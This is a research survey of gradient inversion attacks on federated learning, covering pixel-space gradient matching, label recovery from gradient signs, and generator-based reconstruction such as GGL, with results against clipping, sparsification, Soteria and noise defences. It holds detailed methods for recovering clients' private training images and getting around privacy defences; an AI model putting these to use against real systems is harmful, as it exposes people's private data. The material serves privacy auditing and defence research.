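# Recovering Federated Training Images with Generators: Latent-Vector Search, Generator-Weight Fitting and Trained Inversion Models

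## How a shared gradient can reveal a training image

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners. Each client, such as a phone, hospital or bank, computes an update to the model from its own data and sends only that update to a central server, which combines the updates. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with photographs and typed text on mobile phones as their main examples. The update is usually a gradient, a list of numbers, one for each adjustable weight in the model, giving the rate at which the model's error changes as that weight changes.

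Gradient inversion means trying to reconstruct data from the gradient it produced. Some of these attacks use an image generator, a neural network that turns a vector of numbers into a picture, to supply candidate images. They developed from simpler attacks that adjust pixels directly, and they use the same objective and the same way of finding the label. Generator-based attacks exist largely because more than one image can fit the same gradient, which was a problem for the simpler attacks.

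### One round of training

At the start of a round, the server sends the client model's weights, θ, to a random fraction of the clients. Client k runs its n_k images through the model, measures the error against the correct labels with a loss function, and computes the gradient of that loss with respect to θ.

Under the FedSGD protocol, short for federated stochastic gradient descent, the client sends the average gradient g_k over all its images, and the server takes a single step:

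θ ← θ − η Σ_k (n_k / n) g_k

Here η is the step size and n is the number of images across the participating clients. Under federated averaging (FedAvg), the client takes many local steps before it reports. For example, a client with 600 images that makes five passes over them in batches of 50 takes 60 steps. It then sends its new weights, and the server can work out only the net change, by subtracting the weights it sent out. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) stress this difference in *SoK*, a critical survey of gradient inversion, because much of the attack literature assumes the simpler FedSGD case.

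McMahan and colleagues expected that sharing updates instead of raw data would help privacy. They argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. But they acknowledged in a footnote that if a model has one input per dictionary word, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. They thought image models would be harder to attack, but still vulnerable.

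The usual attacker is an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn private data from what it receives. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) defines such a server as one that may store and process each client's update separately, but may not alter the model's architecture or send out weights that do not represent the real global model. The server knows θ, the architecture, the gradient, the image size and the number of images. A malicious server could put a suitable layer at the front of the model and read the images off almost directly, but a client might inspect the model and notice.

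### Why a gradient holds an image at all

The leak is easy to see in a single fully connected layer, which multiplies its input x by a weight matrix A and adds a bias b, so its jth output is h_j = A_j·x + b_j. Let δ_j be the derivative of the loss with respect to h_j. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights A_j is δ_j x and the gradient for the bias b_j is δ_j. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x. Suppose two pixels have the values 0.2 and 0.9 and δ_j is −0.5. The client sends −0.10 and −0.45 for the weights and −0.5 for the bias, and dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers 0.2 and 0.9.

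Geiping and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If only fully connected layers come before a fully connected layer with a bias, the gradient uniquely determines a single input, provided some of the derivatives are not zero. But image classifiers usually begin with convolutions, which are small filters that slide across the picture. A filter's gradient adds up contributions from every position, so the simple division fails and the attacker has to search for the image.

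### Gradient matching in pixel space

Write F(x) for the gradient that an image x produces in the client model, given its label. The private image x* produced the shared gradient g = F(x*). Gradient matching looks for an image whose own gradient comes close to g:

min over x of D(F(x), g) + λR(x)

D measures the distance between two gradients, R penalises candidates that do not resemble natural images, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Two distances are in common use:

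- Squared distance: ‖F(x) − g‖²
- Cosine distance: 1 − ⟨F(x), g⟩ / (‖F(x)‖ ‖g‖)

Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two gradients, not their lengths. For R, many attacks use total variation, which *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines as the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels. It is high for random speckle and low for smooth surfaces.

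Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) built the first well-known attack of this kind in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. The attack used squared distance and no penalty, and worked as follows.

1. Fill a dummy image and a dummy label with random Gaussian noise.
2. Run the pair through the client model and compute the gradient it produces.
3. Measure the squared distance between this gradient and g.
4. Differentiate the distance with respect to the pixels and the label, and change both so as to shrink it.
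5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. For images they ran 1,200 iterations.

Step 4 differentiates a gradient, so the client model must be twice differentiable. Zhu and colleagues replaced the ReLU activation, which has a sharp corner at zero, with the smooth sigmoid function. They also removed the strides (the jumps by which a filter can skip positions) and used randomly initialised weights. Under these conditions, the attack recovered handwritten digits, house numbers, small colour photographs and faces, with a mean squared pixel error below 0.03 on all four datasets. The error of an earlier generator-based method stayed above 0.2. They described their outputs as the original training samples and those of the earlier method as synthetic look-alikes.

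The first version of the search was slow for a batch of N images. All N! orderings of the batch give the same gradient, and Zhu and colleagues suspected that this left the optimiser without a clear direction. When they updated one image at a time, the search converged again.

### Reading the label from a sign

Searching for the image and the label together often produced the wrong label. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that the label of a single image can be derived from its gradient without a search. The derivation holds for any classifier trained with the standard cross-entropy loss on one correct class per image.

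The classifier's last layer gives each class i a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities p_i. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of class i is p_i for every wrong class and p_i − 1 for the correct one. Since each probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, the derivative is negative for the correct class and positive for all others. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the first class is correct, the derivatives are −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3.

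The client does not send these derivatives, but it does send the gradient for the last layer's weights. The part of that gradient for class i equals the derivative for class i times the vector of activations entering the layer, which is the same for every class. If the activations come from a ReLU or a sigmoid, they cannot be negative, so the label y* is the one class whose weight gradient has a negative sign. With other activation functions, the attacker looks for the class whose weight gradient points in the opposite direction to all the others.

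In 1,000 runs per dataset, the sign rule found the correct label every time. The joint search in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* found it in 89.9% of runs on handwritten digits, 83.3% on the 100-class photograph set CIFAR-100 and 79.1% on faces. This form of the sign rule needs a separate gradient for each image. Du and colleagues describe later methods for batches, which infer which classes are present and how many images belong to each.

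Generator attacks rely more heavily on recovering the label than pixel-space attacks do. In *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use the recovered label both to compute the loss for each candidate and to set the class of object the generator produces.

### Scoring a reconstruction

Researchers compare a reconstruction with the private image by three measures. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, restates the mean squared pixel error (MSE) on a logarithmic scale in decibels. For pixels scaled from 0 to 1 it is

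PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / MSE)

Each tenfold drop in error adds 10 dB, so an error of 0.1 gives 10 dB and an error of 0.01 gives 20 dB. At 20 dB a pixel is typically off by a tenth of the full brightness range, which is easily visible. Zhu and Blaschko (2020), in *R-GAP*, put the limit of visible difference at an error of about 0.0001, or 40 dB. The 0.03 ceiling in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* is about 15 dB.

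SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two images by brightness, contrast and local pattern, and equals 1 when the images are identical. LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares the activations that the two images produce inside a trained image classifier. *AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on detecting generated images, describes how LPIPS collects activations at several layers, rescales each channel by a learned weight, takes the difference between the two images, averages it over the picture and adds up the layers. A lower score means the images are more similar. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which introduced LPIPS, reports that comparing such activations matched human judgements of similarity far better than PSNR or SSIM.

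The choice of measure matters especially for generator attacks, because a sharp, plausible picture of the wrong object can score well on LPIPS and badly on PSNR.

### From small networks to realistic ones

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* worked on smooth networks with random weights. Geiping and colleagues aimed to attack the kind of network people actually train. They argued that a gradient's length mostly reflects how far training has progressed, while its direction carries the information about the image, so they replaced squared distance with cosine distance. They also added a total variation penalty and confined pixels to the range from 0 to 1. Instead of L-BFGS, an optimiser that has to estimate higher-order derivatives, they used Adam, a standard first-order method, and gave it only the signs of the pixel derivatives.

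On 100 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and the original smooth, untrained network, the old method averaged a PSNR of 46.25 dB and the new one only 18.00. On a trained ResNet, a common deep architecture, the new method did better, with 13.95 dB against 6.90. The ResNet result matters more because federated learning uses networks like that one. PSNR is misleading here, though, because the new method's images from the trained ResNet looked better than those from the untrained ResNet, which scored higher at 19.83 dB.

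Geiping and colleagues removed the components of their method one at a time, using a trained ResNet-18 and ten images, and found that the optimiser mattered most. The full method reached 20.12 dB. Returning to L-BFGS cut this to 5.13 dB, and returning to squared distance cut it to 15.13 dB. Removing total variation, the only component that encoded any knowledge of what images look like, lowered the score only to 19.96 dB, a difference well within the statistical error.

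The attack also produced recognisable reconstructions of full-size ImageNet photographs from a trained 152-layer network. It recovered much of two pictures of a tench, a kind of fish, but almost nothing of a picture of a black swan. Some reconstructions took on features typical of their class, and some objects appeared in the wrong place or twice. When the gradient was averaged over 100 images, most reconstructions were unrecognisable, but the subject was still visible in a handful.

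Later assessments of pixel-space attacks have been less favorable. Du and colleagues found that they work only in the early stages of training and that simple processing of the gradient stops them. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, judged them the most practical attacks because they require only what the server already has. But they found the results unsatisfactory, and worse with larger batches and several local steps. Gradients can still reveal training images by other methods. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, solve for the images in closed form, without gradient matching. By only observing one FedSGD round of an honestly trained network, their attack recovers 94–100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128 images.

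### When several images fit one gradient

Two different inputs can produce exactly the same gradient, even though a gradient often has far more entries than an image has pixels. Zhu and Blaschko found such inputs and named them twin data. An example arises in a two-class network with ReLU activations, no bias terms and logistic loss. If μ is the margin by which the network favours the correct class, the gradient fixes the quantity −μ/(1 + e^μ). As μ increases from zero, this quantity falls and then rises, so two margins can give the same value, as 0.5 and roughly 2.5 do. The margin in such a network scales with the brightness of the input, so an image with a margin of 2.5 has a twin at about a fifth of its brightness. Gradient matching cannot distinguish them, and when Zhu and Blaschko started the search near the twin, it ended at the twin.

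The existence of twins, different images that produce the same gradient, does not by itself protect privacy, because a darker copy of a private photograph still reveals its contents. A shortage of constraints hides an image more effectively. Zhu and Blaschko compared, layer by layer, the number of unknown inputs with the number of independent constraints that the gradient and weights supply. A convolutional layer has few weights, so its gradient supplies few constraints. The mean squared error of the reconstruction was about 4 × 10⁻⁹ where the constraints outnumbered the unknowns by 484, and around 0.06 in two networks that had 405 fewer constraints than unknowns. Extra parameters deeper in the network did not make up for a shortage close to the image, so Zhu and Blaschko concluded that architecture matters more than the number of parameters.

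Batches bring a further ambiguity, because the shared gradient is an average:

g = (1/B) Σ_j F(x_j*)

Any other set of B images whose gradients have the same average fits equally well. In the fully connected layer, if two images affect an output equally and a certain pixel is 0.2 in one and 0.8 in the other, the division that returned the pixel for a single image now returns their average, 0.5. Optimisation attacks have a similar problem. *ARES* (2026) describes the contributions of different samples as entangled, and the search as harder as a result.

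Researchers disagree about how far ambiguity explains the failures of pixel-space attacks. Jeon and colleagues hold that a gradient often contains too little information to recover the data without prior knowledge. Wang, Lee and Lei (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably*, reply that earlier researchers inferred this from failed attacks, which can also fail because the search is hard. They prove that for sufficiently wide fully connected networks, a single gradient at randomly chosen weights identifies the training samples, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding them. They also point out that the general matching problem is NP-complete even for one sample, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Their theorem does not cover the trained convolutional networks in the experiments above, where the gradient can supply too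 few equations to determine the image. Missing information and hard searches probably both contribute to the failures, to degrees that vary with the network.

In either case, outside knowledge of what images look like helps the attacker by ruling out false solutions and narrowing the search. Total variation is a weak form of this knowledge because, as Li and colleagues observe, many non-image signals also satisfy it. When a client adds noise to its gradient or compresses it, attacks that depend on total variation return unrealistic pictures.

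### Bringing in a generator

A generator G, with weights w, takes a latent vector z and returns an image G(z). The best-known kind comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. The generator produces images from random vectors, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real photographs. After training, the discriminator is no longer needed, and the generator can turn almost any random vector into an image resembling a photograph. Diffusion models also generate images, but they start from noise and remove it step by step. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) credits both GANs and diffusion models with recent gains in reconstruction quality.

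The latent vector z is much smaller than the image x. Jeon and colleagues give its size as 100 numbers for DCGAN, an early GAN, and 512 × 16, or 8,192, for the later StyleGAN. A colour image has 3,072 values at 32 × 32 pixels and 196,608 at 256 × 256. An attacker who searches over z instead of x has fewer unknowns, and every candidate already looks like an image. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), on attacks against federated vision transformers, gives the same reason for using a generator. However, the search can return only images that the generator can produce, and these may share the private image's class and main features but not its exact content.

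Many generators are class-conditional, meaning that they take a label y along with the latent vector z and produce an image G(z, y) of that class. The attacker infers the training image's label y* from the sign of the last layer's gradient and fixes it, so z only has to account for variation within the class, such as pose, colour and background.

Gradient matching was combined with generators before *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. Zhu and Blaschko trace gradient matching to Zhibo Wang and colleagues, who used it as one component of a GAN-based attack and did not notice that it worked better alone. Later work combined it with generators again in several ways, which Guo and colleagues sort into three types by what the attacker optimises.

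| Route | What the attacker optimises | What stays fixed | What the attacker must own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-vector optimisation | The latent vector z | The generator's weights w | A generator pretrained on images like the clients' |
| Generator-parameter optimisation | The generator's weights w | The latent vector z | A generator network, with pretrained or random weights |
| Trained inversion model | The weights of a network that maps gradients to images, before the attack | Everything, once the private gradient arrives | An auxiliary dataset that resembles the clients' data |

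Latent-vector and generator-parameter optimisation keep the objective D(F(x), g) + λR(x) but replace x with the generator's output, and they run a new search for every gradient. Some methods use both; Jeon and colleagues, for example, search z first and then adjust w. To use a trained inversion model instead of gradient matching, the attacker computes gradients for images in the auxiliary dataset, trains a network to reconstruct each image from its gradient, and then gives that network the client's gradient. *Learning to Invert* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used this method to attack both images and text, and broke defences that had held against earlier attacks.

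Needing data that resemble the clients' is a real constraint on an attacker, because clients do not tell the server what their data look like. Du and colleagues therefore class knowledge of the data distribution as a strong assumption, though they allow that a server can sometimes guess. For example, a server that knows its clients hold images of faces can pretrain a generator on public portraits.

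## Searching the latent vector of a fixed generator

The main example of latent-vector optimisation, which searches over the input z of a fixed generator, is Generative Gradient Leakage (GGL). Li and colleagues introduced it in 2022, and Guo and colleagues chose it to represent the approach in their 2025 evaluation. Li and colleagues assumed that the client deliberately degrades its gradient before sending it, a harder setting than pixel-space attacks usually face, and they wanted a generator trained on public photographs to make up for the lost information.

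For faces, they trained a DCGAN at 32 × 32 pixels on about 162,000 pictures from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. For ImageNet, they used BigGAN, a large class-conditional GAN already trained by other researchers, and shrank its 256 × 256 output to 224 × 224. Both generators take a latent vector of 128 numbers, while a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture has 150,528 values.

### One pass through the attack

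The server starts with the client model's weights θ, the shared gradient g and the generator G. It then proceeds as follows.

1. Infer the label y* from the sign of the last layer's gradient.
2. Give y* to the generator as its class input and keep it fixed. BigGAN needs this input. The DCGAN for faces has none, so there the label matters only in step 5.
3. Draw a latent vector z at random from a standard normal distribution.
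4. Generate the image G(z) and resize it to fit the client model.
5. Run the image through the client model with the label y* and compute its gradient, F(G(z)).
6. Alter this gradient in the way the client's defence appears to have altered the real one, and measure its distance from g.
7. Add a penalty if z looks unlike the vectors on which the generator trained, change z so as to lower the total, and return to step 4.

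In symbols, the attack solves

min over z of D(g, T(F(G(z)))) + λR(z)

This is the gradient-matching objective with G(z) in place of the image, T as the attacker's estimate of the defence, and a penalty R on z instead of on the pixels. The reconstruction is the image G produces from the final z.

Step 1 has to work on a degraded gradient, and it usually should. An untrained classifier with 1,000 classes gives each class a probability of about 0.001, so the derivative is about −0.999 for the correct class and about 0.001 for every other class. Rescaling the gradient cannot change a sign, and deleting its smallest entries removes those for the wrong classes first. Random noise can flip signs, but the entries for the correct class are so much larger that they should still stand out.

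### Estimating what the defence did

Li and colleagues write the gradient that the server receives as g = T(F(x*)) + ε, where T is a systematic change and ε is random noise. Ignoring T would mislead the search. Suppose one layer's true gradient has length 10 and the client shortens it to 4. If the attacker tries the private image, its gradient has length 10, and the squared distance from the received gradient is 36 instead of 0. A wrong image with a shorter gradient could easily score better. The attacker therefore applies the same change to every candidate's gradient before comparing it with the received gradient. The client does not disclose its settings, but for three common defences the server can estimate them from the gradient.

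**Gradient clipping** limits the length of the gradient, usually layer by layer. With a bound S, it replaces a gradient v with v / max(1, ‖v‖/S). Any layer's gradient longer than S is scaled down to length S, so the attacker uses the length of each layer's received gradient as an estimate of S. If that gradient was already shorter than S, the estimate is too low, but T still leaves the private image's gradient unchanged.

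**Gradient sparsification**, originally meant to save bandwidth, keeps only the largest gradient entries and sets the rest to zero. The attacker counts the non-zero entries in each layer and, if 10% remain, keeps only the largest 10% of each candidate's gradient.

**Soteria** defends a single fully connected layer. The input to that layer is the model's internal representation of the image. Before computing the gradient, the client identifies the elements of this representation that would most help a reconstruction and removes a set share of them. This has the same effect as masking parts of the layer's gradient with zeros. The attacker can see where the zeros are and applies the same mask to each candidate's gradient. Even without a generator, an attacker can exploit the fact that Soteria defends only one layer. *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage* (2021) describes an attack that models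 each layer's gradient separately and uses total variation as its only image prior.

T cannot remove additive noise, however, because the server may know how strong the noise is but not which random numbers the client drew. Against this noise, GGL relies entirely on the generator to rule out the unrealistic pictures that a noisy gradient would otherwise allow.

The correction matters most for clipping and Soteria, which distort the loss surface far more than noise or sparsification do, according to the paper's own plots. It also shows that a better defence would have to avoid changes the attacker can estimate. *CENSOR* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the client sample several updates at right angles to its true gradient and send one that still reduces the model's error. Shortening a gradient or deleting some of its entries never produces a vector at right angles to it, so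 neither kind of estimate would recover this change.

### Keeping the latent vector in range

A GAN can produce badly distorted images when its latent vector z is far from the random vectors used in training, yet a distorted image might still match the gradient. Li and colleagues tried two penalties to keep z in the range used in training.

The first uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

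R(z) = −½ Σ_i (1 + log σ_i² − μ_i² − σ_i²)

Here μ_i and σ_i are the element-wise mean and standard deviation of the latent vector. The penalty is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, as in a standard normal distribution, and it grows as they move away from those values.

The alternative looks only at the length of z:

R(z) = (‖z‖² − k)²

where k is the number of entries. If each of 128 entries comes from a standard normal distribution, their squares add up to 128 on average, so a typical vector incurs little penalty. A vector whose entries all equal 2 has a squared length of 512 and a penalty of 147,456. A vector of zeros also does badly, although zero is the most likely value for each entry taken alone, because random vectors of this size almost never come out that short.

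To choose among these terms, they attacked ten CelebA images with the Adam optimiser. Squared distance between gradients gave a mean PSNR of 15.68 dB with the KL penalty and 15.54 dB with the length penalty. Cosine distance gave 15.35 and 14.32 dB, respectively. They adopted squared distance with the KL penalty, but the scores varied between images by a standard deviation of at least 2.6 dB, so ten images are too few to establish a real difference. The choice of distance does matter for defended gradients, because squared distance is sensitive to the gradient's length. GGL therefore needs T to cope with clipping, while an attack that uses cosine distance is largely unaffected by clipping.

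### Why the search is hard, and which optimiser to use

Searching 128 numbers instead of 150,528 is still difficult, because each candidate passes through a deep generator and then through the calculation of a gradient in a second deep network, and both steps are strongly non-linear. The resulting loss surface has many local minima, where every small change to z makes the match worse although a much better match exists elsewhere.

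Adam, the usual optimizer for pixel-space attacks, follows the slope of the loss from a starting point and can easily end in one of these minima. Li and colleagues compared it with two methods that need only the value of the loss at each z they try, not its slope. These methods also avoid differentiating a gradient, which pixel-space attacks have to do.

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the losses seen so far, uses it to predict the loss at untried points and the uncertainty of each prediction, and chooses the next point from both. The standard version works poorly in many dimensions, so the attack used TuRBO, a variant that concentrates on a promising region and moves or resizes it as results come in. The search began with 256 points and kept every entry of z between −2 and 2.

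The other method was the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). It keeps a normal distribution over latent vectors, draws a batch of 50 from it, and computes the loss for each. It then shifts the distribution towards the vectors with the lowest loss and stretches it along the directions in which they differed, so that the next batch concentrates where the loss is lower.

They ran all three on images from each dataset without any defence, repeating the attacks with different random seeds.

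| Optimiser | Updates | CelebA PSNR (dB) | CelebA LPIPS | ImageNet PSNR (dB) | ImageNet LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2,500 | 13.70 | 0.14 | 2.44 | 0.80 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 1,000 | 10.95 | 0.22 | 5.78 | 0.62 |
| CMA-ES | 800 | 11.50 | 0.21 | 5.74 | 0.57 |

Adam did somewhat better than the other two methods on faces. On ImageNet it recovered nothing useful beyond the class, which the attacker already had from the label, and its results depended heavily on where it started. The other two methods found images that resembled the private one and gave much steadier scores. Li and colleagues suggest that Adam fell behind on ImageNet because its photographs vary enormously, while CelebA portraits are all aligned in the same way, and because BigGAN is a deeper and more complicated network than the DCGAN. However, CMA-ES also had a larger budget than Adam, trying 40,000 images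 (50 in each of 800 updates) against 2,500.

Earlier work on image editing suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the generator. In *Transforming and Projecting Images into Class-conditional Generative Networks*, Huh, Zhang and colleagues (2020) searched BigGAN's latent space for 160 ImageNet pictures, comparing images directly instead of matching gradients. Adam still often got stuck in poor local minima. Its LPIPS (lower is better) averaged 0.41 over 18 random starts, against 0.39 for CMA, but its best result of the 18 was better than CMA's, at 0.33 against 0.37. CMA was less sensitive to its starting point, but slow to refine a solution once it was close. BasinCMA, a hybrid that alternates CMA with steps of Adam, beat both, with an average of 0.29 and a best result of 0.26. They also found that gradient descent often works for generators of well-aligned faces but frequently fails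 for more varied subjects such as cars, the same pattern that GGL later showed.

Later results weaken the case against gradient-based search. *GIFD* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that searches the generator's inner layers after the latent vector, but it also reports results for a version that searches only the latent vector, using gradient descent with an optimiser designed for latent vectors. On ImageNet pictures at 64 × 64 pixels, this version reached 13.95 dB, compared with 13.39 dB for GGL with CMA-ES in the same paper's tests. On faces, it reached 16.99 dB, compared with 15.13 dB. The two attacks used different distance measures, so the optimiser may not explain the whole gap, but gradient descent clearly did not fail as it had in the GGL experiments.

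Jeon and colleagues searched a latent space before GGL did, also with a standard gradient method. Using a StyleGAN2 generator and batches of four 64 × 64 ImageNet pictures, they averaged a PSNR of 14.27 dB and an LPIPS of 0.32, against 13.78 dB and 0.44 for the search over pixels. Their search quickly found a plausible image and then stopped improving, which they attributed to the generator's limits. Plain Adam and BigGAN may therefore work unusually badly together.

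CMA-ES is hard to scale to many latent numbers because it tracks how every pair of them varies together. This takes 8,256 values for one vector of 128 numbers and 131,328 for four vectors at once. StyleGAN2 has a larger latent vector, and Fang and colleagues could not run GGL on it with batches of more than two images.

### Results against four defences

Having settled on CMA-ES, Li and colleagues tested GGL on defended gradients. The client model was a ResNet-18 with random weights, which classified CelebA portraits by gender and ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The client computed each gradient from a single image in a single training step. These are favourable conditions for an attacker, but the defences were fairly strict:

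- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1
- clipping with a bound of 4
- sparsification that removed 90% of the entries
- Soteria with 80% of the representation removed

They compared GGL with four pixel-space attacks, running each attack four times and keeping the result with the lowest loss. The table compares GGL with one of these attacks, *Inverting Gradients*. Each cell gives PSNR in decibels, then LPIPS.

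| Defence | CelebA: GGL | CelebA: *Inverting Gradients* | ImageNet: GGL | ImageNet: *Inverting Gradients* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 11.08 / 0.19 | 3.12 / 0.83 | 5.71 / 0.59 | 5.11 / 0.87 |
| Clipping | 11.19 / 0.17 | 12.65 / 0.30 | 6.52 / 0.56 | 8.44 / 0.75 |
| Sparsification | 11.15 / 0.16 | 3.87 / 0.80 | 6.69 / 0.52 | 5.24 / 0.88 |
| Soteria | 10.14 / 0.26 | 4.63 / 0.80 | 6.05 / 0.57 | 4.34 / 0.87 |

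Under noise, sparsification and Soteria, the pixel-space attacks returned pictures that revealed little, while GGL produced clean images related to the originals. Its faces matched the private photographs in gender, hairstyle, hair and skin colour, head position and background colour, but they were not the faces of the same people. On ImageNet, its reconstructions showed the general composition of the private picture.

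Clipping is the exception because it shortens the gradient without changing its direction, so it barely affects *Inverting Gradients*, which uses cosine distance. On ImageNet with clipping, that attack reached a PSNR of 8.4 dB against GGL's 6.5 dB, though GGL had the better LPIPS, 0.56 against 0.75. On CelebA, *Inverting Gradients* again had the better PSNR and GGL the better LPIPS. An observer who wants to know exactly what the photograph showed may learn more from the pixel-space attack's reconstruction, even though it looks worse.

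The ImageNet scores look strangely low. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a plain mid-grey image scores at least 6.02 dB against any picture, and GGL scored less than that under noise. The pixels probably ran from −1 to 1, which would lower every score by about 6 dB. Comparisons within the table are unaffected, but these figures can't safely be compared with those from other papers. When Fang and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, GGL scored between 12.7 and 12.8 dB under all four defences.

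The scores may be this steady because the attacker's estimate of T undoes the damage to the gradient, as intended, or because GGL uses so little information from the gradient that degrading it hardly matters. Two results favour the second explanation. The undefended ImageNet score in the optimiser comparison, 5.74 dB, was no better than the defended scores, although the two experiments may have used different images. And when Guo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random noise, GGL still produced images of the right class.

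Li and colleagues also tested clipping and noise together, the standard way to achieve differential privacy (a formal limit on how much a released gradient can reveal about any one record). The combination gave a lower PSNR than either defence alone, but the image was still recognisable. With Soteria on CelebA, they raised the share of the representation removed from 0 to 80%. Removing just 10% seriously weakened the pixel-space attacks, whereas the Soteria paper had reported that such attacks still worked with up to 40% removed on CIFAR-10. The labels may explain the difference. A CIFAR-10 label names the object in the picture, but a CelebA label gives only the person's gender, so the protected layer holds much less information about what the picture shows. GGL recovered the person's general appearance at every setting.

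For batches of four images and for several local training steps, the GGL paper gives example reconstructions but no scores. The examples still show a fair amount of the private images' content. The paper cautions that its findings may not extend beyond the defences and datasets it tested, and it recommends GGL mainly for auditing how much a given defence leaks.

### What the attacker must have beforehand

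GGL needs the correct label. The sign rule recovers it for a single image, but labels are harder to recover for a batch. Fang and colleagues used a method that assumes no two images in a batch share a label, and on a ten-class face dataset it made frequent errors once the batch held more than two images. These errors worsened the results of every attack they tested. A wrong label is especially harmful with a class-conditional generator, because the search is then limited to images of the wrong class.

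The generator is the more demanding requirement. Li and colleagues trained theirs on one part of CelebA and attacked images from another, and BigGAN had likewise been trained on ImageNet's own training images. The training data included no private images but matched them about as closely as possible. Li and colleagues also tested a looser match, using cropped and resized pictures from Google Images, and found that GGL still revealed a reasonable amount of information about them. But when Guo and colleagues used a generator trained on ImageNet to attack CIFAR-100 images, GGL's reconstructions were not even similar in subject, although the client model was untrained and the batch held a single image.

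How much this requirement limits the threat depends on what the attacker wants. *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026) objects that it defeats one of the main reasons for the attack, which is to get data the attacker could not otherwise obtain. This objection is more persuasive for something like rare medical scans than for faces. A server with enough similar scans to train a generator may have little need for the clients' scans, but an attacker who already has millions of public portraits may still want to see a particular client's photograph.

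Using a generator also does not eliminate the computation needed to attack each image. *GUIDE* (2025) says latent-space search makes reconstruction faster and more stable but often needs further fine-tuning for every target image. Newer attacks still do this per-image work. *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, which describes GGL as often missing fine details, searches over z only to find a plausible starting image and then adjusts the generator's weights as well.

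## Why a fixed generator returns a look-alike and not the original

An attacker who searches only the latent vector usually gets a picture that resembles the private image without reproducing it. Three causes contribute. First, the generator may be unable to produce the private image. Second, among the images it can produce, the one whose gradient matches best may not be the one most like the private image. Third, a class-conditional generator produces the right kind of object when given the label, so a result can pass for a recovery even if the search extracted little else from the gradient.

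### The images a generator can produce

The range of a generator is the set of images G(z) that it can output. An attack that uses a fixed generator always returns an image from this set, however informative the gradient and however long the search. BigGAN's latent vector has 128 numbers, while a 224 × 224 image has 150,528 values, so BigGAN's range is a very small part of the space of possible images.

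If the latent vector z is a single number and the image has three pixels, G(z) traces a curve through three-dimensional space as z changes smoothly, and almost every point in that space lies off the curve. In the same way, a smooth generator with k latent numbers covers at most a k-dimensional surface. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) proved that when a network is built from common kinds of layers and its latent vector has fewer dimensions than the image, its outputs occupy zero volume in the space of images. Continuity alone would not guarantee this, because some continuous curves, called Peano curves, fill a square. Adding a class input changes little, since 1,000 classes give at most 1,000 k-dimensional surfaces.

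The same geometry limits each step of the search. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, worked this out for a different attack, model inversion, which reconstructs typical members of a class from a trained classifier. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the image's pixels with respect to the latent numbers. A small change Δz in the latent vector changes the image by about J Δz, so the image can move in at most k independent directions. If the optimiser follows the slope of the loss L with step size η, the image changes by about

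Δx ≈ −η J Jᵀ ∇ₓL

Here ∇ₓL is the correction that would reduce the loss if every pixel were free to change. Multiplying it by J Jᵀ removes any part that points away from the generator's surface. A random direction in d dimensions keeps only about √(k/d) of its length when projected onto k of them, which is roughly 3% for BigGAN at this image size. In their experiments, Peng and colleagues found that the loss gradients lined up with the generator's surface only slightly better than random directions.

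A fixed generator filters out any change to the image that it cannot express. This filtering is thought to be the reason generators help, because most of what it removes is noise that would spoil the picture. But it also removes genuine corrections that an attacker needs to recover the exact image. CMA-ES, the optimiser in GGL, does not follow the slope of the loss, but it has the same limit because every candidate it tries is still an image G(z) made by the generator.

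Natural photographs also occupy a tiny part of the space of all pixel combinations, and a private photograph could lie very close to the generator's surface even though that surface has zero volume. The error therefore depends more on the photograph's distance from the surface than on the number of dimensions. *Compressible Latent-Space Invertible Networks for Generative Model-Constrained Image Reconstruction* (2020) reports that this distance is significant even for images like those in the generator's training data. It warns that the result can be "plausible but wrong" because a good GAN makes realistic pictures.

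A GAN can miss large, obvious objects. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) used a segmentation network, which labels each pixel by object type, to compare a GAN's pictures of churches with its training photographs. People, cars and fences took up fewer pixels in the generated pictures. According to a later survey, *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), GANs tend to leave out such objects altogether instead of drawing them badly. The omission is hard to notice because nothing in the picture looks wrong.

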